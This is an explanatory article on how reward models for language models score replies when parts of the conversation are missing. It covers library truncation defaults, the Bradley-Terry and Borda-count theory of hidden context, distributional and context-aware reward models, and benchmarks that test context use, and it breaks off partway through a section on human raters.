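# Reward models that judge replies without the full context

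## What does a reward model see when it scores a reply?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a language model's reply is, given the reply's context. The context consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the language model), the earlier messages, any documents or tool results, and the latest request. Developers train the reward model on judgements about which of two replies is better, then use its scores to train chatbots and other language models, to filter training data, and to pick the best of several candidate replies. Part of the context may never reach the reward model, because the conversation exceeds a length limit or an earlier processing step leaves text out. The reward model then scores the reply as a response to an incomplete version of the conversation.

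Suppose a tenant starts a conversation with a chatbot by mentioning that the lease forbids drilling into the walls. After several messages about paint and lamps, the tenant asks how to put up a twelve-kilogram mirror. One reply explains how to find a stud, drill a pilot hole and drive in a screw that will bear the weight. The other suggests standing the mirror on a chest of drawers and leaning it against the wall, with rubber pads under the frame. The second reply is better for this tenant because drilling would break the lease.

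With only the opening message removed, the tenant's request becomes an ordinary question about a heavy mirror, and the drilling instructions become the better answer because they are more complete and make the mirror less likely to fall. Nothing in the remaining text indicates that a message is missing.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of reward models. OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, a guide to an open-source training library, gives the standard training order as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then reward model training, then reinforcement learning.

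Training a reward model requires preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same context and a label for the better one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which a worker chats with a model and then chooses between two replies. Early projects recorded the strength of the choice on an eight-point scale, but the reward model's training data kept only which reply won. The winning reply may still be a poor answer, since it only has to be better than the other one.

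Developers then fit the reward model to the labels. Write x for the context, y₁ and y₂ for the two replies, and r(x, y) for the score. The usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability that the first reply is the preferred one:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen reply and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss to minimize is the average over the dataset of

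−log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))

A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the chosen reply 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen reply 2 points lower.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a page in the manual of the training library TRL, notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and recommends a small extra loss term to keep rewards centred on zero. Any quantity that depends only on the context also cancels, since both replies share the context. Recognising that a request is hard or a conversation is long therefore doesn't lower the loss by itself. Context lowers the loss only where it helps to separate the two replies, so if the better reply in a dataset is recognisable from its own text, a model can reach a low loss while hardly using the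 context.

In the last stage the policy, the language model in training, writes replies to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The policy receives no explanation with the score. If the reward model ranks the mirror replies the wrong way round, training pushes the policy towards drilling. The same scores also have simpler uses. Best-of-N sampling draws N replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents as a first step before full RLHF, uses the scores to select better training data.

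### Kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next word. In OpenRLHF's sample code for loading one, a small added layer called the score head converts the model's internal state at a token (a word or piece of a word) into a number, and the code uses the number at the final token as the score. By then the model has processed the whole input, so even the first message in a conversation can affect the score if the input includes it.

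A generative reward model gives its judgement as text. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a minimal version. The model reads the context followed by two replies, labelled A and B, and outputs one letter. The probability of that letter is the preference score. He and colleagues shuffle the order of the replies in the training data, because a model can otherwise learn to favour whichever comes first. Larger generative reward models write an explanation before the judgement.

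Developers also use general language models as judges, prompting them to choose between replies or rate them, without special training for the job. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that gives a reward model four replies to a prompt and, in most of its domains, counts how often the right one scores highest. They tried both a four-way choice and separate ratings, and kept the better result for each judge. Specialised models were competitive with these judges. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with eight billion parameters, averaged 84.1, against 79.5 for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

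The designs also differ in how much room they leave for context. A scalar model has to fit only one reply alongside the context, while a pairwise model has to fit two and a judge that picks among four replies has to fit all four. With an input limit of 8,192 tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens each, the scalar model has 7,192 tokens left for the conversation, the pairwise model has 6,192, and the four-way judge has 4,192, minus whatever the judge needs for its written verdict.

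### Where context goes missing

The most mechanical cause of missing context is the length limit. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* defines its limit as the maximum for prompt and response together, so a long reply leaves less room for the conversation. When the text is too long, the software cuts it from the start or the end. Cutting from the start removes the system prompt and opening messages, where people tend to put standing facts like the tenant's lease. Cutting from the end removes the last part of the reply, or the entire reply if the conversation alone fills the limit.

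Data preparation can also remove context, whatever the length of the conversation. A dataset may store the user's and assistant's messages without the system prompt. If that prompt required the model to answer only in French, or to give no legal advice, a reply that followed those instructions will look odd or evasive.

Some pipelines keep only one turn of a longer conversation, often the latest request and its reply. In the mirror case, that leaves a bare question about hanging a mirror. Sample code on Hugging Face's reward modelling page keeps the first turn instead. It converts a public dataset of votes between chatbots into preference pairs, taking only the first prompt and first response from each record. In a record with several turns, the vote covers the whole conversation, but the resulting pair attaches it to the opening exchange, even if the losing chatbot made its mistake three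 questions later. The code is meant to show a data format, and many records have only one turn, but people do copy sample code.

Documents and tool results are easy to lose because they often sit in separate fields. For models that call tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, Hugging Face asks that every training example include the tool calls, the tool responses and the list of available tools. Without the responses, a fare returned by the booking system looks the same to the reward model as an invented one.

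A reward model can also be given a summary in place of the history. An accurate summary of the tenant's conversation would be "The user is furnishing a rented flat and has asked about paint and lamps." This fits any length limit and reads as complete, but it omits the lease clause. Clipping removes text by a rule that a developer can look up, whereas a summary keeps whatever its writer, often another language model, treated as important before anyone had asked about a mirror.

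### What training libraries do with over-long examples

A developer who doesn't decide how to handle length gets the library's default. TRL is a useful example because it is widely used. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the first stable version on 31 March 2026, describes it as now powering production systems. TRL's defaults differ between reward model training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* covers the DPO settings. For comparison, the table also includes the prompt-loading code of verl, a reinforcement learning library; the function in PyTorch's *truncate* that shortens text for the torchtune library; and the settings in EasyDeL's *dpo config*.

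| Library and task | Version | Length limit | Over-long examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, reward model training | 1.x (2026) | 1,024 tokens by default | Drops the pair if either sequence is too long | Hugging Face |
| TRL, DPO | 1.10 (2026) | 1,024 tokens by default | Keeps the start, cuts the end | Hugging Face |
| OpenRLHF, reward model training | 0.10.2 | 8,192 tokens in the sample command | No rule in the guide | OpenRLHF |
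| verl, prompts for the policy | 0.5 | 1,024 tokens by default | Drops the prompt | verl |
| torchtune, general function | Not stated | Set by the user | Cuts the end | PyTorch |
| EasyDeL, DPO | Not stated | Set by the user | Keeps the end, cuts the start | EasyDeL |

Dropping pairs that exceed the length limit is the cleanest rule, since every remaining pair is whole, but it removes long examples from the training data. The TRL default of 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 English words for the conversation and reply together, so a developer who keeps it trains a reward model only on short exchanges. The model may later have to score conversations many times longer than any it was trained on. One long reply is also enough to remove a pair, so the rule discards many comparisons between a thorough answer and a brief one.

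Cutting the end of a reward model's training pairs to fit a length limit can leave replies that break off in mid-sentence. If the conversation alone exceeds the limit, the cut removes both replies and the two inputs become identical. The reward gap is then zero whatever the parameters are, the loss stays at log 2 (about 0.69), and the pair has no influence on training, yet no error appears. For DPO, Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* warns that a limit set too low discards a significant portion of the tokens. It also notes that TRL no longer has separate limits for prompts and replies, and tells users to filter or shorten over-long text themselves before training. Those cuts then happen in private preparation scripts and leave no trace in the training configuration. In DPO training on pictures and text, however, a cut that removes image tokens can cause an error.

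In the tenant's case, the start was cut, so the reply stayed intact but some of the context was lost. A fine-tuning tool from Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, also protects the response by default and shortens the earlier text first, because a training example without its answer is useless.

In March 2026, TRL developer albertvillanova (2026) proposed in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* that the library remove this choice and always keep the start. Another maintainer surveyed other libraries' DPO and fine-tuning code in reply and found that keeping the end was the exception. According to that survey, Axolotl drops over-long DPO pairs and LLaMA-Factory mostly keeps the beginning. OpenRLHF leaves the cut to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and then puts an end-of-text marker on the last token, so a cut-off reply ends the same way as a finished one. The same maintainer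 thought it made more sense to drop over-long examples than to cut them. The developers closed the proposal without adopting it, but the current DPO documentation lists "keep_end" as deprecated, with removal due in version 2.0.

After training, the input limit that matters is the one set when the reward model runs. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* shows how to host an open reward model, Llama-3-8b-rm-700k, on its own server, and sets the limit there to 8,192 tokens. Anyone choosing a reward model from a leaderboard should look up this limit separately. The ranking by Malik and colleagues, for example, reports an average and six domain scores for each model but doesn't list input length.

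### Three views of one conversation

The policy that writes a pair of replies, the person who labels them, and the reward model that learns from the label may each see different text. When all three see the tenant's lease, the label favours the reply that suggests a leaning mirror, and the reward model can learn why.

Suppose the labeller read the whole conversation but the reward model receives the clipped version. The label is correct, but the reason for it is missing from the input. Other people who ask about heavy mirrors own their homes, and their labels favour drilling. The reward model can't distinguish their conversations from the tenant's, so the best it can do is fit the average preference across all of them. If the labeller also read only the clipped version, the label itself favours drilling. The reward model can then score perfectly on held-out data of the same kind while being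 wrong about the tenant, so ordinary accuracy checks would not detect the error.

How much the labeller knows depends on how the work is organised. In the Anthropic interface, the labeller had written the user's side of the conversation and so knew every turn. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the replies, since people may favour replies that flatter them. Using a second person might reduce that bias, but that person would know only what the screen displays.

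Developers sometimes deliberately show the policy a different prompt from the one the reward model sees. Lambert describes a way to build pairs for instruction following in which the developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g, asks again without the letter rule, and marks the first poem as chosen. Lambert stresses that the stored prompt must include the rule, because the first poem was chosen for following it. In Lambert's example, the poem written without the rule also happens to be weaker, so the label might still be right if the stored prompt left the rule out, but a developer could not count on that across thousands of pairs.

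*RewardBench 2* uses the same method. To obtain off-topic replies, Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly rewrite people's prompts, collected answers to the altered versions, and used the results as wrong answers to the original prompts. For some factual questions, they added a system prompt that told the model to make subtle errors. The reward model under test rightly never receives that system prompt, because the erroneous reply would then be the one that followed instructions. The reward model can therefore see a different context from the model that wrote the reply, as long as its input contains the request against which the replies were labelled.

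During reinforcement learning, only the policy and the reward model process the conversation, without a labeller. In OpenRLHF, the reward model server has its own length limit, separate from the one in the policy's training command. OpenRLHF's *Quick Start* sets the policy's limit to 8,192 tokens, the same as in the server example. If a developer later raises the policy's limit to handle longer conversations but forgets to raise the server's, the policy will answer the whole conversation while the reward model scores the answer against only part of it.

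### Absent context and ignored context

When a reward model ranks drilling above leaning, either of two different errors may have produced that same ranking. The lease message may have been missing from the model's input, or it may have been there but had too little effect on the score.

Scoring both replies with and without the message in the input can show whether the problem is a missing message or a model that makes little use of it. If adding the message changes which reply gets the higher reward, the model can use the information, and the fault lies in the pipeline that removed it. If the gap between the two rewards barely changes, the model makes little use of the message, and a longer input limit will not help. Fixing that requires different training data or a different model. How often reward models make little use of text they receive is an empirical question.

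A low score on a test does not by itself show that a reward model ignored part of the prompt. In one domain of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues add a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to each prompt, and offer one reply that obeys it and three that do not. They also checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the reply worse in other ways. The reward model is given the constraint and would have little basis for choosing without it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picked the right reply 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of its failures may come from ignoring the constraint, and others from applying it but missing a letter, which language models are prone to do because they process text in tokens rather than letter by letter.

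A reply can also reveal some of the missing context. If the second reply had begun "Since your lease rules out drilling", the reward model would have had the decisive fact. Such references reduce the harm from clipping, but the reward model can't check them, so a reply that invented a lease clause would look the same to it.

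## When does missing context reverse which reply is better?

Losing part of a conversation often doesn't change which reply is better. If the tenant's missing message had been about paint, the drilling instructions would have been the better reply with or without it. The lease message matters because it makes the other reply better.

Write x for the part of the context that the reward model receives and z for the missing part. Let u(x, z, y) be the utility of reply y, a number for how good the reply is for someone whose full context is x and z together. The utility gap between two replies is

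Δ(x, z) = u(x, z, y₁) − u(x, z, y₂)

and the first reply is better when the gap is positive. A reward model without z gets the same input from every conversation that shares x, so it has to give them all the same verdict. The verdict that does the most good overall follows the sign of the average gap, in which each possible z counts in proportion to how often it accompanies x:

Δ̄(x) = Σ_z p(z | x) Δ(x, z)

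A preference flip occurs when Δ(x, z) and Δ̄(x) have opposite signs. In every such conversation, even an ideal reward model that isn't given z ranks the replies incorrectly.

The visible text can contain hints about the missing text. If a tenant mentions a strict landlord, a ban on drilling is more likely, which changes p(z | x) and may change the sign of the average. Missing text causes the most error when it determines which reply is better and the visible text gives no hint of it.

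### When a summary is harmless

Summarizing and clipping both use a rule to turn a full history h into a shorter text s. A clipping rule might be "keep the last 8,000 tokens". For a given pair of replies, replacing h with s is harmless exactly when the preference between the replies is the same for every history that the rule shortens to s.

Suppose the first reply is better under every history that produces the text s. A judge that picks the first reply whenever it reads s is then never wrong. Now suppose that two histories, h and h′, both produce s, but the first reply is better under h and the second is better under h′. The judge reads the same text in both cases, so it gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them.

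The summary of the tenant's conversation mentions the rented flat, paint and lamps but no lease clause. It fits both a history in which the lease forbids drilling and one in which the landlord has offered to lend the tenant a drill. Adding the lease clause distinguishes the two histories and makes the summary harmless for the mirror question. The summary could still reverse which reply looks better if the tenant next asked which lamp would suit the walls, because it omits the paint colour. Whether a summary is harmless therefore depends on the request and the replies, and its writer usually knows neither in advance.

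Calling missing context harmless means only that a reward model could still identify the better reply without it, and a particular model may still get it wrong. The condition also covers only which reply scores higher, not by how much. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so a summary that shrinks the gap from 10 to 1 keeps the ranking but can weaken the push towards the better reply.

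### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to take for a headache. Reply A recommends ibuprofen. Reply B recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen. In an earlier message that the reward model can't see, the user may have said that they take blood thinners, in which case ibuprofen is dangerous because it adds to the risk of bleeding. For illustration, let the utility gap, A minus B, be +1 for users who don't take blood thinners and −10 for users who do, and let 15 percent of the people who send this request take them.

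The average gap is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−10) = −0.65, so a judge without the earlier message should prefer paracetamol. This is the wrong choice for 85 percent of users, but each of them loses only 1, so the average loss is 0.85 per conversation. Always preferring ibuprofen would be wrong for only 15 percent of users, but the average loss would be 1.5 because each of them loses 10. A judge that had the message would choose the better reply for every user, so the average loss would be zero.

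Reward models usually learn from choices, however, and have no direct access to utilities. Suppose the labels come from the users themselves, who know what medicines they take, and that each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Users without blood thinners choose ibuprofen with probability σ(1), about 0.73. Users with blood thinners choose it with probability σ(−10), about 0.00005. Across all users, the probability of a label for ibuprofen is

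0.85 × 0.731 + 0.15 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.62

A Bradley-Terry model that fits these pooled labels scores ibuprofen higher than paracetamol by log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5, although paracetamol has the higher average utility.

The disagreement arises because a label records which reply won but little about by how much. If ibuprofen were ten times as harmful to users on blood thinners, with a gap of −100, the average gap would fall to −14.15, but the fitted reward gap would stay at +0.50 because those users were already choosing paracetamol almost every time.

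| Share of users on blood thinners | Average utility gap | Probability of a label for ibuprofen | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.45 | 0.69 | +0.82 |
| 15% | −0.65 | 0.62 | +0.50 |
| 35% | −2.85 | 0.48 | −0.10 |

Once more than about 9 percent of users take blood thinners, recommending ibuprofen has lower average utility than the other reply. The fitted reward model doesn't score it lower until that share reaches about 32 percent. Between those shares, the model gives the ibuprofen reply the higher score even though it does more harm on average, and this happens even with unlimited data and perfectly informed labellers.

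### Pooled labels work like votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result that explains this example. It defines hidden context as any information that influences the labels but is absent from the reward model's input. This includes the missing part of a clipped message and the identity of the labeller. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot learns from the feedback of mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

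Their theorem states that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such labels ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. For a set of n replies, the Borda count of reply y is

BC(y) = (1/n) Σ p(y, y′)

where the sum runs over all the replies y′, and p(y, y′) is the probability that y wins a comparison with y′ when the hidden context varies from one comparison to the next. A reply's comparison with itself counts as one half.

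The proof looks at the point where training can't lower the loss any further. Leaving aside an optional penalty on large scores, each reply y then satisfies

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ p(y, y′)

with both sums over the other replies. The left side is the number of comparisons the fitted model expects y to win, and the right side is the number it does win on average. Since the left side rises with r(y), a reply that wins more often overall must have a higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces the theorem with a similar proof.

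With only two replies, the Borda count picks the same winner as a majority vote, which ibuprofen wins with 62 percent. With three or more, a reply can win a majority against every other reply and still lose the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three replies, here labelled P, Q and R. P has the highest average utility, at 6, followed by Q at 2.8 and R at 2. P beats each of the others in 60 percent of comparisons, but Q beats R in 90 percent. Q's wins over R raise its Borda count to 0.60, above P's 0.57. A reward model trained only on comparisons between P and Q would rank P higher, but adding comparisons with R reverses the order.

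The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared, and that the model is flexible enough to give each reply any score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models learn from a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise across prompts, so they only approximate the Borda rule.

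Pooled labels sometimes rank replies the same way as average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every reply, independently for each. Careless mistakes by labellers might come close to meeting this condition. Whether someone takes blood thinners doesn't meet it, because that changes the value of recommending ibuprofen far more than the value of recommending paracetamol.

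Where the rankings differ, collecting more labels of the same kind can't correct the error. A population in which every user had a utility gap of +0.50 would also choose ibuprofen 62 percent of the time, and for that population ibuprofen would be better on average, so the pooled labels don't distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when users always choose the reply that is better for them, no deterministic method can recover the average-utility ranking in every case. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of at least three replies, not just pairwise choices.

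Other work measures the size of the loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies labels from a mixture of users who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, as in the headache example. For such data, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the best option's average utility is at most β(1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β) times that of the Borda winner, where utility runs from 0 to 1 and β measures how strongly choices respond to it. The headache example corresponds to a β of 10, which gives a limit of about 10. If utility is measured from the worse reply in each case, paracetamol averages 1.5 and ibuprofen 0.85, a ratio of about 1.8, which is far below the limit.

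Missing context also raises the training loss. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when labels come from groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error it can't remove, however flexible it is. In the headache example, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.495 with the earlier message and 0.663 without it. A developer who saw only the higher figure couldn't tell whether the cause was missing context or ordinary disagreement between labellers.

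### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context. Their distributional reward models output a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. If reply y₁ beats y₂, its training loss is

−log Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced score levels. A wide distribution indicates that a reply's value depends on something outside the input. For a whole dataset, the researchers compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for.

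They tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Labellers had judged one part of the data by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness, and the reward model wasn't told which criterion applied. At first it could often infer the criterion from the request, since most requests in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open language model. The version with a mean and standard deviation had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 on the mixture. The method should produce a lower r² when a relevant fact is missing, as the criterion was in the mixture.

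The distribution can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply higher. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored it higher for 25.1 percent of prompts. The ten-level model's rate was 32.1 percent in normal use, but fell to 13.4 percent when the researchers ranked replies by the 1st percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 percent with both ranking methods, 2 points below the ordinary model's.

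In the headache example, a cautious ranking of this kind would favour paracetamol if the model had learned that ibuprofen's value varies widely. It couldn't learn this from the pooled labels for this one pair, because they determine only the ratio inside Φ, about 0.31, and not which reply's value varies more. The model would also need comparisons with other replies, some clearly better and some clearly worse. Even then, it couldn't identify the users for whom ibuprofen is the better choice.

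### Prediction error and guessing error

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) object that a distribution still doesn't settle which reply is better in an individual comparison. They propose stating or inferring the context first, then judging the replies in that context. Their argument is based on a bound that separates two sources of error.

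Write Δ_z for the true gap in context z, and p(z) for the probability of z given the visible text. Let Δ̂_z and p̂(z) be the reward model's estimates of the same quantities. The true average gap is Δ = Σ p(z)Δ_z and the estimated one is Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z)Δ̂_z. Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)Δ̂_z gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)(Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z(p(z) − p̂(z))

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

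|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The sum weighted by p(z) is the prediction error, which comes from misjudging the replies even when the context is known. The sum weighted by |Δ̂_z| is the error from guessing the context wrongly, and it gives wrong guesses more weight where the context matters more.

Suppose a reward model has the correct gaps for ibuprofen, +1 for users who don't take blood thinners and −10 for users who do, but estimates that 5 percent of users take them when the true share is 15 percent. Its prediction error is zero. Its guessing error is 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.1, which equals the distance between its estimated average gap of +0.45 and the true average of −0.65. If a user is known to take blood thinners and the model assumes they don't, the error is 11.

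An ordinary reward model doesn't estimate contexts separately, but Pitis and colleagues use the split to analyse it. In the headache example, the pooled model's reward gap of +0.50 is what a model with the correct gap for each context would produce if it used about 4.6 percent as the share of users taking blood thinners, instead of the true 15 percent.

The bound limits the error in the gap between two replies, not the number of wrong verdicts. A tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal replies, while a large error may leave the order unchanged if one reply is far better. How much the split helps depends on what counts as context. With no added context, all of the error is prediction error. If the context includes which reply is preferred, prediction is trivial, but guessing that context is as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between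 these extremes, where one short description of a user could settle many comparisons.

### Comparisons that reverse by design

The proposal works only if reward models judge replies well once they have the context. Ordinary test data can't show whether they do, because the better reply is often recognisable without the context. On Preference Bench, an existing test with a stated criterion for each comparison, the open reward model Mistral RM chose correctly 89.4 percent of the time without the criterion and 91.5 percent with it.

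Pitis and colleagues therefore built a dataset, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), in which each pair of replies comes with two contexts, each favouring a different reply. They began with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good replies and two criteria that reasonable people might hold, one favouring each reply. The criteria had to concern different qualities, which ruled out pairs such as "concise" and "detailed". GPT-4 Turbo then checked the results and rejected those that failed any requirement. It also turned each criterion into a scenario of at most 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it, and checked the results again. This left 10,167 paired examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

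In one example, the prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply draws on nutrition and history, and the other on the economics of the food industry. The nutrition essay is better for a student finishing a project in a nutrition class, and the economics essay for a student entering a business competition.

A judge that ignores the context gives the same verdict in both situations and is right in exactly one, so its accuracy is 50 percent however well it judges replies in general. The researchers made a context-aware reward model by fine-tuning Mistral RM on about 34,000 comparisons, about 60 percent of them from RPR. The table compares its accuracy on the test prompts with that of several models that had no such training.

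| Judge | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.749 |
| Context-aware model | 0.511 | 0.985 | 0.962 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 0.523 | 0.876 | 0.773 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 0.516 | 0.925 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 0.50 | 0.901 | 0.748 |
| Human check, 100 comparisons per column | – | 0.970 | 0.950 |

Without fine-tuning, all the models do worse with scenarios, where they have to work out what the person needs. Scenarios are closer to a real conversation, in which a user might mention taking blood thinners without saying what that means for taking ibuprofen. Fine-tuning removes most of the difference on this dataset. It also helps, though less, on a benchmark based on system prompts that wasn't in the training data, raising accuracy from 0.679 to 0.787.

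These accuracies are probably higher than the same models would reach on real conversations. One language model wrote both the replies and the contexts, and the researchers designed the comparisons to be easy to judge once the context is known. The context-aware model was trained on examples made by the same process. The human check was small, and the researchers did it themselves, though without seeing the labels. All the conversations have a single turn, and most are in English. The context is one short, relevant statement, whereas a reward model in real use may have to find the decisive sentence among thousands.

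The researchers also tried the harder task of guessing the context. They took 1,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-4 write a plausible context for each from the prompt and the two replies. With these guesses, the context-aware model's agreement with the votes rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. It reached 90.9 percent when GPT-4 was also shown which reply the voter preferred, but the context it wrote could then reveal that preference to the model. Guessing worked better with a record of the person's earlier choices. Across five invented user profiles, agreement averaged 52.8 percent with no profile, 76.2 percent with a profile inferred from 32 past choices, and 80.3 percent with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo simulated these users' choices.

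### Criteria that models ignored

Pitis and colleagues also added unusual instructions to comparisons that already had a human or synthetic preference label. Under a "nonsense" criterion, replies were supposed to be nonsensical and ratings random, so agreement with the original labels should have fallen to 50 percent. Under a "negative" criterion, the judge was supposed to rate poor replies higher, so agreement should have fallen well below 50 percent.

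Several models' preferences barely changed when they were given a nonsense or negative criterion. With the nonsense criterion, UltraRM agreed with 71.8 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 77.1 percent without a criterion. With the negative criterion, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct agreed with 86.5 percent of the labels on Preference Bench, compared with 88.3 percent without one. GPT-4 Turbo followed the criteria much better, agreeing with 49.8 percent of the Arena votes under the nonsense criterion and 39.3 percent under the negative one. The context-aware model agreed with 53.5 and 51.8 percent of the same votes, so the negative criterion cancelled its usual preference there without reversing it. On Preference Bench, however, the negative criterion reduced its agreement to 29.3 percent.

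The nonsense results are harder to interpret than the negative ones because the criterion calls for both rewarding nonsense and rating at random, and only the first would lead a judge to mark sensible replies down. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct agreed with only 28.9 percent of the Preference Bench labels, which fits the demand for nonsense. The negative criterion is unambiguous, and a reward model that fails to respond to it would be unlikely to respond to a passing mention of a lease.

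### Later tests

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the closest later test, evaluated 24 model configurations, many of them newer. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in style, such as formality or technical detail, and four versions of the request, each suited to a different reply. A judge that ignores the request would get 50 percent of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best reply of the four 25 percent of the time.

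The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97 percent, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the highest accuracy in choosing among four replies was 49.27 percent, from a much larger general language model. These figures are far below those for RPR, which suggests that high accuracy on RPR overstates how well reward models handle less obvious reversals. The gap doesn't mean that reward models have become worse, because the tests differ in difficulty. Zhou and Li also reworded each request without changing its meaning, and the Skywork model ranked all four replies in the same order for all three wordings only 57.95 percent of the time. Their data are synthetic too, and the decisive information is in the request itself, so the model doesn't have to recall anything from an earlier message.

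*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models can find one relevant fact among many. Models received a user profile with about 200 statements about the person's values and four about their style preferences. The best model's accuracy rose from 42 percent without the profile to about 75 percent with it. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99 percent, though the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged correctly under those conditions. The 25-point difference is still informative because the full profile contained the same relevant statements.

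Other benchmarks vary the context but test less directly whether the better reply changes. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that existing reward models generalise poorly to new written principles. However, it generated new replies for each principle, so a judge could sometimes choose correctly by recognising the better text, without applying the principle. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps the replies fixed and reverses the labels on a user's past choices. It then counts how often a correct verdict changes to match the reversed labels, which measures the response to context separately from general accuracy.

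A reward model can also respond to context too readily. *PairPref* (2026) tests AI assistants for this by using the same request and candidate replies in two situations. A remembered preference should guide the answer in only one of them. An assistant that always follows the preference, or never does, scores zero on the main measure. A reward model would similarly overreact to context if it marked down replies suggesting ibuprofen whenever a user mentioned any medicine. It would be right about users on blood thinners but wrong about those taking hay fever tablets.

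## How do human ratings change when raters see less of the conversation?

People write many of the labels that train reward models, and they too may have read only part of the conversation. Researchers can measure how this affects their judgement by showing several raters the same reply with different amounts of the earlier conversation. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) did this in *Context Does Matter*, using 40 conversations from ReDial, a public dataset in which one person asks for film recommendations and another gives them. The conversations are short, usually 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words each.

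Siro and colleagues recruited 78 experienced US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Raters saw the latest exchange alone, with the three messages before it, or with the seven messages before it, which the researchers treated as the full history. Raters judged relevance by answering yes or no to whether the recommended film fit the request, and they rated usefulness on three levels. Three people rated each reply with each amount of context, and the majority decided its label.

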